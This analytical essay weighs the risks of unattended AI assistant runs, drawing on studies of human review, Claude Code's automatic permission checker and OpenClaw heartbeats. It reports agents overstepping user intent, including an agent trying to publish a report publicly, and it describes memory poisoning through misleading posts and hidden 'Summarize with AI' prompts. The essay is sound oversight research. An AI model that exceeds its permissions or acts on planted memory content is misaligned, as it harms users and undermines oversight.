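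The user of a mail filter knows in advance everything it can do. Shavit and colleagues characterise agentic systems partly by behaviour that nobody has specified in advance, and they rate rule-based customer-service software as less adaptable than a human representative. "Move mail from this address" leaves nothing to decide later, but "Archive anything that looks like a newsletter" requires a judgement about every message, and the user can't know beforehand whether the school's monthly bulletin will count. A user who writes the filter has in effect approved each of its results, while one who gives the looser instruction has approved only a kind of result and left the model to decide what belongs to it. The definition of an unattended run therefore covers assistants and excludes fixed rules.

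### Which questions bear on risk

Who or what starts a run is mostly a matter of convenience. If ChatGPT summarises a mailbox on a schedule at seven, it reads the same mail as if the user had asked then. Event-triggered tasks are the exception when a stranger can cause the event, because the stranger then controls when the task runs and some of the text the model receives.

When an assistant only produces something to read, its choice of task is a matter of convenience. A dull Pulse card wasted a few seconds of its reader's time. The choice affects risk once the assistant can act on it without approval, because a poor choice then has consequences of its own.

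Watching helps only if the person can recognise a mistake and stop it in time, so it offers hardly any protection in a run that lasts a few seconds. Google warns that if a schedule runs while a Spark user is offline, they may be unable to stop an unintended action. A user who is online can press Stop in Chrome's side panel to end the browsing there, but Gemini may then try to continue the task by other means, including the remote browser. To cancel the task completely, the user has to press Stop in Spark's text box.

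Consent affects risk most directly, because it is the last chance to prevent a mistake. If a user reads an email before it goes out, it matters little whether a schedule started the run or whether anyone watched the drafting. Standing permission protects less than approval of the finished email, because the user gives it before the assistant has written anything.

Whether a user sees the result afterwards also affects risk, though later review can't prevent the first mistake. Shavit and colleagues recommend giving users a ledger of what an agent has done, and argue that actions users can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. Archiving a newsletter meets that standard, unlike sending an email. Review matters more for recurring tasks because a faulty instruction will run again. A daily task that wrongly archives one message per run will have hidden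 seven messages if the user checks after a week, or thirty after a month.

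## Does the absence of a person change the risk?

The case for treating unattended runs as riskier than attended ones rests on four premises:

1. In ordinary use, a person sees the assistant's output before anything follows from it.
2. That person stops a useful share of errors.
3. An unattended run removes this check.
4. Nothing of equal strength replaces it.

If all four are true, an assistant doing the same work will cause more harm when nobody checks it. If people stop hardly any errors, or if software stops them just as well, running the assistant unattended adds little risk. Much of the evidence comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents in large numbers.

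### Whether anyone looks first

In an ordinary chat, a wrong answer about train times does no harm until the user acts on it. Agents act during the run, and many users have stopped checking each action even when they are at the screen.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the use of Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when the tool asked for approval before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 previous sessions turned off all approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. In later figures from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

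On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a second model decides whether each action may go ahead. In October, the company announced the same default for most Claude apps. A user who keeps that setting may watch the whole session without approving anything.

Unchecked actions sometimes go wrong while the user is nearby. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. People write such reports after something has gone wrong, so the figures don't show how often auto-approval works well.

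These findings weaken the contrast between present and absent users, but people still take part in most agent work. When Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents, a human appeared to be involved in 73%. This is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. A person at the screen can also step in without being asked, which someone who is asleep can't do. New Claude Code users interrupted 5% of turns (the work Claude does between starting and stopping), and experienced users interrupted about 9%.

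### How many errors people catch

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August article. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. Such figures don't prove that approval is a formality, though people often cite them as proof. If 3% of the commands were harmful and users refused exactly those, a 97% approval rate would mean perfect reviewing. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work. They may read plans more carefully than commands, or plans may give them more to disagree with.

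Anthropic tested how often people catch a dangerous command during a coding study. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to take part. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

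The result may overstate how badly real users do. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result to justify a product change that makes long autonomous sessions easier to run. But people who know they are being tested usually take more care, and the test was realistic in placing a single dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones.

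Errors that look like good work are harder to test for. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two others, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the remaining two. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

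In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but often the extra checks couldn't have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, the participant's check did expose the fault, but the participant didn't recognise it.

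Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Practice with agents didn't help, but knowledge of the subject did. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%. Overall, participants fixed 28% in the first half and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results from the first.

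A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes the experiment closest to everyday assistants. In it, 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading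 private information.

The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Yan's other numbers allow an estimate of the absolute rates. The rules group wrote 140 rules, four per person, so it had 35 members. Together they faced 245 overreaching actions and let 148 through, which means they stopped about 40%. If the reported gaps are simple differences between averages, automatic review stopped about 54% and case-by-case approval about 60%.

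Sixty per cent is far better than Anthropic's testers managed. The actions were easier to judge, since anyone can understand that an agent is about to spend money. More importantly, seven of the 18 were out of bounds, and the participants had just practised on examples. Users would soon abandon a real assistant that overstepped that often, and they have very little reason to stay alert with one that oversteps once a month.

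Part of this problem is automation bias, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

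Something similar appears in real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on particular lines fell by 22%. The rise in approval followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, and approvals of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period, so better code may explain only some of this. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

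People therefore stop between about 5% and about 60% of errors, depending on how often errors occur, how easy they are to understand and how many prompts came before. None of the experiments measured people looking after their own mailboxes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes the field for using artificial checking tasks in most controlled studies.

### What is lost when nobody is there

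A person's departure doesn't always make a run unattended, since a run that needs an approval may wait for it. A run that does continue unattended seems, by definition, to remove the human check. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies ways in which people and agents fail each other, including the case where users regain control only after a consequential action has begun or finished.

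In Yan's study, the 35 participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they often agreed when the agent asked. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. If all the participants had been out and the agent had held its questions until they returned, only those 15 actions would have gone ahead in the meantime. That is 6% of the overreaching actions the agent attempted, compared with 60% when the users were there to approve them.

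This would have been safe but not very useful, because most of the legitimate work would have waited too. People in the group answered about eleven prompts each during the 18 actions. People who expect to be away would probably choose "allow" more often, since a scheduled task that stops every night is hardly worth having. The danger comes more from the permissions people give so that the work can continue without them than from their absence.

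Besides catching errors, a person gives the assistant information it needs. By Anthropic's count, about a third of interruptions in Claude Code were to supply missing technical context or make a correction. When Claude stopped on its own, it offered a choice between approaches 35% of the time and asked about a vague or incomplete request 13% of the time. If nobody is there to answer, the assistant has to wait or guess. Guessing makes errors more likely, and with no one present they are also less likely to be caught.

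*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several earlier systems in which people and agents working together outperformed agents working alone. It attributes the value of human involvement partly to users' knowledge of their own preferences and circumstances. For example, a user knows that "dinner with Sam" means dinner with their brother, not their boss, but even a very capable assistant can't know this if it isn't written down anywhere.

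Users can give some of this help earlier. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Plan Mode in Claude Code, where Claude sets out all its intended steps and the user edits or approves them before work starts. For a single job that will run tonight, reading one plan carefully may protect the user better than answering fifty prompts. It works less well for a recurring task, because a user who approves a plan in January knows little about the emails that will arrive in March.

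### Automatic permission decisions

Developers have begun using a model to review actions when no person is there to do it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) explained that the old default made it impossible to start a large task and walk away. In auto mode, a separate model checks potentially damaging actions before they run, allowing those it considers safe and blocking the rest. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way. The checking model sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude's justifications can't sway it.

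Anthropic tested the system on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees.

In most of the misses the company examined, the checking model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't asked Claude to overwrite the code's history. This weakness matters for scheduled tasks because the only evidence of consent may be one vague sentence from months ago.

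Even so, the automatic check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did, stopping 937 of 1,053, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the check would have allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, about half a percentage point more than the check alone and 76 points more than the testers alone.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that another model graded as seriously harmful and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

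For dangerous commands in programming, then, there is now a substitute as strong as an ordinary human reviewer. Anthropic claims no more than that for auto mode, which it calls "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure." It concedes that someone who already examines every action carefully may be worse off with it. In March it warned that the check could let through risky actions when the user's intention was ambiguous or Claude lacked context, and recommended using it in isolated environments. In August, when it made auto mode the default, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

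The result is also hard to generalize from coding to calendar tasks. Anthropic built the check to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Moving a dental appointment to a day when the user will be abroad is none of these, but the user would notice the mistake immediately. In Yan's experiment, which tested everyday actions, automatic review and human approval were within about six points of each other, too close to rank them with confidence.

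Auto mode still relies on a person in difficult cases. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If it is running with no way to ask, it ends the process instead. This protects the user's files, but anyone expecting a result in the morning won't get one.

### A formula for the loss

The size of the difference depends on four quantities:

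**expected loss = runs × chance of a harmful error × share not stopped before it takes effect × loss per error**

Here, the chance of a harmful error means the chance per run. Expected loss is an average, so a small expected loss may come from many small losses or from a slight chance of a very large one.

In the simplest case, a person's absence changes only the share of errors that go unstopped. If the person would have stopped a share *c* of errors, the unstopped share rises from 1 − *c* to 1, and the expected loss grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*). The experiments give the following factors, assuming that no automatic check replaces the person.

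| Share the person would have stopped | Basis | Loss without the person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 1.05 times as high |
| 14% | Anthropic's testers overall | 1.16 times |
| 39% | Silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues | 1.65 times |
| 60% | Approval of every action in Yan's study | 2.5 times |
| 90% | A very careful reviewer (assumed) | 10 times |

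Suppose the owner of an online shop has an assistant that handles one complaint per run and decides whether to refund the customer $50. In 1% of runs, it refunds someone who isn't entitled to the money. When the owner reads each decision before it takes effect, they stop 40% of the wrong ones. These numbers are illustrative.

| Case | Runs a month | Chance of error | Share not stopped | Loss per error | Expected monthly loss |
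|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended, daily | 30 | 1% | 60% | $50 | $9 |
| Unattended, daily | 30 | 1% | 100% | $50 | $15 |
| Attended, hourly | 720 | 1% | 60% | $50 | $216 |
| Unattended, hourly | 720 | 1% | 100% | $50 | $360 |
| Unattended, hourly, automatic check stops 80% | 720 | 1% | 20% | $50 | $72 |
| Unattended, hourly, $2 vouchers instead of refunds | 720 | 1% | 100% | $2 | $14.40 |

Going from the attended daily task to the unattended hourly one multiplies the loss by 40. The owner's absence accounts for a factor of 1.67 and the extra runs for a factor of 24. In practice, an hourly task will usually run unattended, because hardly anyone would read 720 decisions a month, and a person who tried would probably be stopping fewer than 40% of the wrong ones by the end of the month.

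The four quantities are multiplied together, so doubling any of them doubles the expected loss. The quantity that can vary most therefore matters most, and that is usually the loss per error. Limiting the assistant to $2 vouchers brings the expected loss of the unattended hourly task below that of the unattended daily one. If the assistant could approve refunds of $5,000, the same hourly task would have an expected loss of $36,000 a month, which no plausible improvement in the owner's attention could offset.

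Anthropic's data suggest that most agent actions currently carry little risk. Only 0.8% of the tool calls it examined appeared irreversible. Claude also rated groups of similar actions for autonomy and risk, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Monitoring email and alerting staff to urgent messages scored 7.5 for autonomy but only 1.7 for risk, and routine checks on whether a computer system was working scored 8.0 and 1.1. Scheduled assistants do much the same kind of work. These figures are a model's estimates, though, and Anthropic cautions that the averages can hide dangerous exceptions.

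### When the same mistake repeats

The table treats each run as a separate chance of error, but mistakes in a recurring task are likely to repeat because every run starts from the same stored instruction. If the shop accepts returns within 30 days of purchase and the assistant counts from delivery instead, it will make the same wrong decision whenever a similar complaint comes up.

An hourly task that somebody checks once a day can repeat a mistake up to 24 times before anyone sees it. In the shop, where each wrong refund costs $50, that could come to $1,200. If the fault is equally likely to start on any of the day's runs, and every later run repeats it, the average is 12.5 wrong refunds, or $625. With a weekly check, the maximum rises to 168 wrong refunds, or $8,400. Checking twice a day instead of once halves the maximum without any change to the assistant.

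Suppose the owner reads each refund before it goes out, notices the fault 40% of the time, and corrects the instruction as soon as they do. On average, 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, wrong refunds get through. But an owner who notices only 40% of errors may also miss the fault in the daily check. If each check has the same 40% chance of finding it, that would take 2.5 checks on average, during which an hourly task could issue 60 wrong refunds. In this example, the owner's absence matters far more once mistakes repeat, because it delays the correction as well as removing the check before each refund.

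The figure of 1.5 is probably too optimistic. It depends on the owner looking at each refund afresh, but someone who has accepted a wrong reading of the rules once is likely to accept it again. Most participants who missed a silent defect were confident that their code was correct. The figure of 60 may be too pessimistic, because a list of sixty similar refunds is easier to notice than a single one. The effect of repetition also depends on the error. Twenty-four wrong payments cost twenty-four times as much as one, but archiving the same email again does no further harm.

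### Timed scripts have done this for decades

Computers have long made backups and sent invoices at night with nobody watching. The objection is that companies would have stopped doing this by now if running unattended were dangerous in itself.

The objection is partly right. A script can also misread a date, and it will do so at every run until somebody corrects it, so repeated errors are not new. But the owner can estimate the chance of an error beforehand better for a script than for an assistant. A script, like an email filter, follows a fixed rule that a programmer can test on difficult cases. Once it has handled a certain kind of invoice correctly, it will normally do so again.

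A model interprets new text at each run and, as Anthropic puts it, decides for itself what to do "rather than following a fixed script", so a good record proves less than it would for a scripted program. An assistant that makes a harmful error in 1% of its runs has a 74% chance of completing its first thirty without one. If it runs once a day, its user may well stop checking after a month without errors, although the chance of one the next day is still 1%. The developer also cannot test every situation in advance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents are meant to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all the sequences of actions they might take.

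An agent's failures can also be harder to notice than a script's, because an agent tries another approach where a script would stop. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automatic check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do. Without the check, the job might have appeared to succeed, and participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues were much better at noticing failures with obvious signs.

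An agent's flexibility can prevent harm too. If a misplaced decimal point turned a customer's invoice into a million-dollar bill, a script would send it, while a model might flag the error first. For regular work, a user can get some of the benefits of both by having the model write a script, testing it, and scheduling the script instead of the model. The script will need fixing when a website it uses changes its layout, but it won't follow instructions in a stranger's email.

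## When a run only reads and reports

A morning briefing has no effect until somebody reads it, so it counts as attended. Many people would also call it harmless, since readers can ignore any card that doesn't interest them. Pulse is a good test of that view because it drew on a great deal of information about its users and used it only to show them cards.

### How Pulse chose its subjects

Pulse had no stored instruction to follow. It drew on the user's chats, memory, feedback and connected apps, as well as news and loosely related material, because OpenAI wanted people to discover things as well as see familiar topics. If a user asked for a particular subject before 10 p.m., it would usually appear among the next morning's cards. The cards ended with the words "That's all for today."

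OpenAI first tested Pulse with college students, many of whom found it useful only once they began telling ChatGPT what they wanted. One student, who was planning his time off during a stay in Taiwan, received train information that he said he would never have looked for. Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* describes other cards from a demonstration, including ones on Halloween costumes, sights in Arizona and the pescatarian dishes at a restaurant where someone was about to have dinner.

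Mistakes in cards like these do little harm. OpenAI gave the example of tips for a project the user had already completed. Even in Tom's Guide's hostile review, *This is hands down the worst new AI tool of 2025*, the complaints were mostly about privacy, clutter and paying $200 a month to learn of a flight that was already in the calendar. The view that these runs are harmless is therefore about right for readers who treat the cards as suggestions. It is weaker for people who rely on a report, and scheduled tasks, which replaced Pulse, encourage that reliance.

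### Wrong briefings and missing alerts

No one seems to have published measurements of how accurate scheduled briefings are. The closest evidence comes from tests in which people asked chatbots about the news. Tom's Guide's *45% of AI-generated news is wrong, new study warns* reports a European Broadcasting Union study that found serious errors in 45% of answers and at least one problem, such as a missing or invented source, in 81%. Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news* gives a figure of 20% for major inaccuracies alone, with little difference between the four chatbots. In one answer, Microsoft's Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006.

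If each briefing had the same 20% chance of a major inaccuracy as one of those answers, the chance of at least one inaccurate briefing in a five-day week would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The true figure may be lower, because the tests used models from 2025, or higher, because a briefing with ten stories has more chances for error than a single answer.

People may be less alert when they read a scheduled report than when they read an answer they asked for, though the model is no less accurate because a timer started it. Someone skimming ten headlines over coffee has no particular reason to doubt any of them, whereas someone who asks about bird flu may notice that the answer doesn't fit their question. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth* advises users to verify important information, and Android Authority's reporter asked for a link with every story so they could check it. Links help readers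 catch errors in the stories they receive, but not find stories the assistant left out.

A missing alert does more harm when the user has stopped checking for themselves. Suppose a parent asks ChatGPT to watch for a recall of their child's car seat, and it misses one. A parent who still looks at the manufacturer's website now and then will find out a few weeks late at most, but one who has stopped looking because ChatGPT is doing it may never find out.

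A developer can reduce missed alerts by making the assistant notify users more readily, but this produces more false alerts. The table uses invented error rates to show the trade-off for a task that runs 720 times a month and finds something the user needs to know in two of those runs.

| Setting | False alerts a month | Correct alerts | Missed events | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
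| Sensitive: 1% false alarms, 10% of events missed | 7.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Strict: 0.1% false alarms, 30% of events missed | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 34% |

Most users would prefer the strict setting, because it sends about two messages a month and most of them are worth reading. It also misses three times as many events. Users can complain about false alerts but rarely know about missed events, so a developer who relies on their feedback will tend to make the assistant too quiet. Pulse's thumbs up and down had the same limitation, since people could rate only the cards they saw.

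### When to interrupt

A correct alert can still fail if it arrives while the user is busy. Research on proactive assistants has focused on this problem. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes an earlier two-week study of 18 people in which timing explained 40% of the variation in whether they accepted an assistant's interventions. They accepted identical suggestions three times as often at moments they considered appropriate. That comparison is partly circular, because the users decided which moments were appropriate, and people who welcome an interruption are likely to accept what it offers. The paper also describes a study in which 24 programmers worked 17% more efficiently when help came at natural pauses, such as after finishing a function. When suggestions came too often, some began waiting for the AI instead of attempting problems themselves.

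Good moments to interrupt are harder to identify in advance. *ProAgent* (2025) studied an assistant that uses sensors to judge when to help. Its 20 participants liked being left alone while they were just browsing and getting shopping advice once they showed interest in a product. A relevant object nearby was not enough reason for the assistant to speak. *Pro²Assist* (2026) describes an assistant that watches a task from the user's point of view and gives step-by-step guidance. Users disliked being interrupted when it misread their actions, and experienced users had less patience with late instructions.

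People also disagree about whether an AI should speak at a given moment. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) presents a test built from unscripted group chats, in which the participants judge where a fixed contribution from an AI would have been welcome. Because their disagreements persisted, the test accepts several placements as correct. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) summarises similar findings that a person's receptiveness to phone notifications depends on the content, the sender and the person's past responses, as well as on whether the person is free.

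In most of these studies, the assistant can observe what people are doing, whereas a scheduled task on a server may have access only to the time and the calendar. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) distinguishes between events that prompt an assistant to check whether help is needed and conditions that determine whether it offers any. In an hourly monitoring task, the timer is the event, and the only condition may be a sentence the user typed weeks ago.

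Pulse avoided most of this difficulty by delivering everything in the morning. But OpenAI was already exploring updates "at the right moments throughout the day", and its dots can now text their users first. Too many badly timed messages could also make people turn notifications off and miss the important ones.

### Subjects the user didn't raise

An assistant that chooses its own subjects can bring up a painful one. Suppose a woman spends several weeks asking ChatGPT about cots and baby names, then loses the pregnancy and doesn't mention it. A Pulse card about nursery colours would then be the same kind of mistake as OpenAI's example of the finished project, but far more distressing. Pulse's safety checks looked for content that broke OpenAI's policies, and a card about nursery colours wouldn't break them.

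People with some mental illnesses may face a more lasting risk. The 2025 article *Technological folie à deux*, whose contributors include UK clinicians, proposes that a chatbot's tendencies and a person's cognitive biases can reinforce each other. Over long conversations, this may strengthen false beliefs, deepen the person's attachment to the chatbot and isolate them from other people. Two of the contributors had seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania.

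In an ordinary chat, the cycle pauses until the person returns to the subject. Pulse chose subjects from past chats, so a man who had spent the evening discussing a conspiracy against him might have woken to new research on it. This example is hypothetical, extrapolated from the clinicians' account. Pulse might equally have sent him something unrelated, which could have helped.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) offers some experimental evidence on vulnerable users. Simulated users with mental-health problems and simulated healthy adults made the same kinds of request to chatbots, and an automated judge rated the replies. The chatbots behaved more worryingly towards the users with mental-health problems. The pattern varied by condition, and simulated users with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally received less worrying replies than the others.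 The simulated users started the conversations, so the experiment doesn't show whether an unrequested message would be worse.

Some safeguards also depend on a live conversation. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, OpenAI promised to pass chats that show acute distress to reasoning models, which follow its mental-health guidelines better. A nightly run can find signs of distress in last week's chats, but it can't detect how the person feels when they open the card.

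Meta has tested a more direct form of unrequested contact. *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (SiliconANGLE, July 2025) describes chatbots that could write first on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* (Engadget) quotes the project's guidelines, which said the project would "help to improve re-engagement and user retention". OpenAI, by contrast, described Pulse as "meant to work for you, not to keep you scrolling".

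Meta confirmed the test and described its limits, according to heise's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*. A chatbot could follow up only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and only if the user had asked it at least five questions. If the user ignored the first follow-up, the chatbot would send no more. These rules protect people who find the messages annoying, but they do less for a lonely person who always replies, because the chatbot stops only when the user ignores it.

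### Private data read without a request

When a user asks what time their flight leaves, the question limits which emails ChatGPT needs to read. Pulse ran without a question, so almost anything in the mailbox might be relevant. Users consented to this once, when they connected Gmail or Google Calendar and switched on "Allow proactive activity", before they knew what would arrive. A person who allowed background reading in October to get restaurant suggestions might not have been thinking of the hospital test results that came in November.

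Users could easily hide Pulse without stopping it. Turning off "Show Pulse in new chats" removed the cards from the main window but left Pulse available in the sidebar. To disable it, users had to turn off a different setting, "Reference memories in Suggestions". OpenAI said it would not train models on content from Gmail and Calendar, but if users had agreed to training in general, it could use Pulse conversations that became part of their chat history. Its help page did not make clear which rule applied to a saved card that summarised an email.

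OpenAI deleted most cards after a day, which limited what someone who borrowed the phone could find. But a user who acted on Tuesday's card without saving it could no longer check what it said if they began to doubt it on Thursday.

### Outside text that enters memory

The harms described so far all involve a report that someone reads or expects. A background run can also influence a user who gets no report, if the assistant remembers what it read and uses it later.

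Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent that people reach through messaging apps. OpenClaw periodically wakes the agent for a "heartbeat", in which it may check email, news feeds or other sources. If the agent finds nothing that needs attention, it replies with a code, and OpenClaw discards the reply, so by default the user sees nothing.

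The heartbeat ran in the same session as the user's chat, and the model received the heartbeat prompt as an ordinary user message. Whatever the agent read during a heartbeat could therefore still be in its context when the user next asked a question. If the user then asked it to save its notes, it could copy the material into files that it would reread in later sessions.

Zhang and colleagues built a private replica of Moltbook, a discussion site used mainly by AI agents, so that no real agents would see the misleading posts. The test agents read these posts during a heartbeat and later received a related task from the user. The posts contained false or one-sided claims but no instructions to the agent, so the experiment tested misinformation rather than prompt injection.

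There were nine cases, three in each of three domains:

- In software security, a post recommended a version of a real package that had a known vulnerability.
- In finance, a post promoted the riskier of two fictional services.
- In academic references, a discussion cited a paper that didn't exist.

An agent counted as misled if it recommended the bad option without mentioning the risk or treated the invented paper as real. A language model judged the responses, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

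In the first study, the user's task came immediately afterwards in the same session. The five agents all used Claude Haiku 4.5 but had different personalities. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, the bold agent was misled in 61% of runs, the cheerful one in 58%, the curious and wise ones in 50% each, and the sceptical one in 17%. The headline figure of 61% is for the agent misled most often, and the average across all five is 47%. Agreement among the commenters had more effect than the poster's status.

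Letting the agents search the web lowered the average only to 44%. They decided whether to search, and sometimes trusted the post even after searching.

The other two studies ended the session before giving the agent its task, so the post could influence the result only through saved memory. Zhang and colleagues varied how strongly the user asked the agent to save what it had learned. In one study the heartbeat sent the agent to only the misleading post, and in the other that post was one of twenty. The table gives the results for runs without web search.

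| User's request to save | Saved (post alone) | Misled later (post alone) | Saved (one post in 20) | Misled later (one post in 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Explicit request to review the whole session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

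The row with no request is a control. Agents that had read the post but saved nothing were never misled in the new session, which is good evidence that the influence came through saved memory.

The other two headline rates, 91% saved and 76% misled, are the highest in their columns. They come from tests in which a heartbeat sent the agent to a single, maximally convincing post, and the user then asked it to review everything and save it. With one such post among twenty, the same request led to 29% saved and 18% misled. Web search reduced the misled rate from 76% to 42% in the first case and from 18% to 11% in the second.

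The benign posts helped mainly by making the agent less likely to save the misleading one. Dividing the rates in the last row suggests that a saved post misled the agent about 83% of the time when the agent had read it alone, and still about 62% of the time when it was one of twenty. The samples are small, though. The percentages are consistent with 45 runs per figure, so the 18% would be eight runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%.

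Zhang and colleagues tested the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. A later update removed heartbeats from the session's transcript when there was nothing to report. They argue that the risk remains, because the agent still processes background material in the same context as the chat, but they didn't test the updated version. They also used only one small model, and a newer one might be harder to mislead. However, they kept the same posts throughout, while a determined attacker could adapt them.

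The results don't transfer directly to commercial assistants. Claude Code starts each scheduled run in a fresh session, and ChatGPT puts the results of a scheduled task in a chat where the user can read them. A Pulse card that a user saved became a past chat, so its contents could influence later cards, but the user had at least seen it. The private notes that a dot can save during unrequested research are closer to the OpenClaw case. No one seems to have published a test of whether misinformation can spread through them.

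Companies are already trying to plant instructions in assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. They reach the assistant only if a user clicks the button, and Microsoft's figure counts attempts, not successes. An agent that browses in the background can encounter misleading text without a click. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that an attack that reaches memory can outlast the run in which it happened.

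### Separate sessions and labelled memories

One way to reduce this risk is to give background runs their own session, so that the material they read doesn't enter the user's chat. OpenClaw already offers this. Its October 2026 documentation, *Heartbeat*, describes a setting that starts each background run, or heartbeat, with no conversation history. The setting is off by default, even though it greatly reduces the cost of a run because the model no longer has to process the whole chat each time.

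Separating the background run from the chat makes it harder to maintain continuity between them. If a user cancels a trip in the chat, a background agent without access to that chat may still send an alert about the flight an hour later. If the user asks about an alert, the agent in the chat may not have the email that prompted it. Developers can pass a short summary between the sessions, but a summary can carry misinformation too. A separate session also offers little protection if the background run can write to the same memory files as the chat.

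By November, OpenClaw had replaced heartbeats with ordinary scheduled jobs. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a new installation gets one such job, which runs every 30 minutes by default and still uses the main conversation. Even so, the risk may have fallen for people who keep the default settings. The October documentation already included instructions for agents to follow a short checklist and not infer tasks from old chats, and users had to set up inbox reviews themselves. An agent with an empty checklist therefore has little reason to read outside text.

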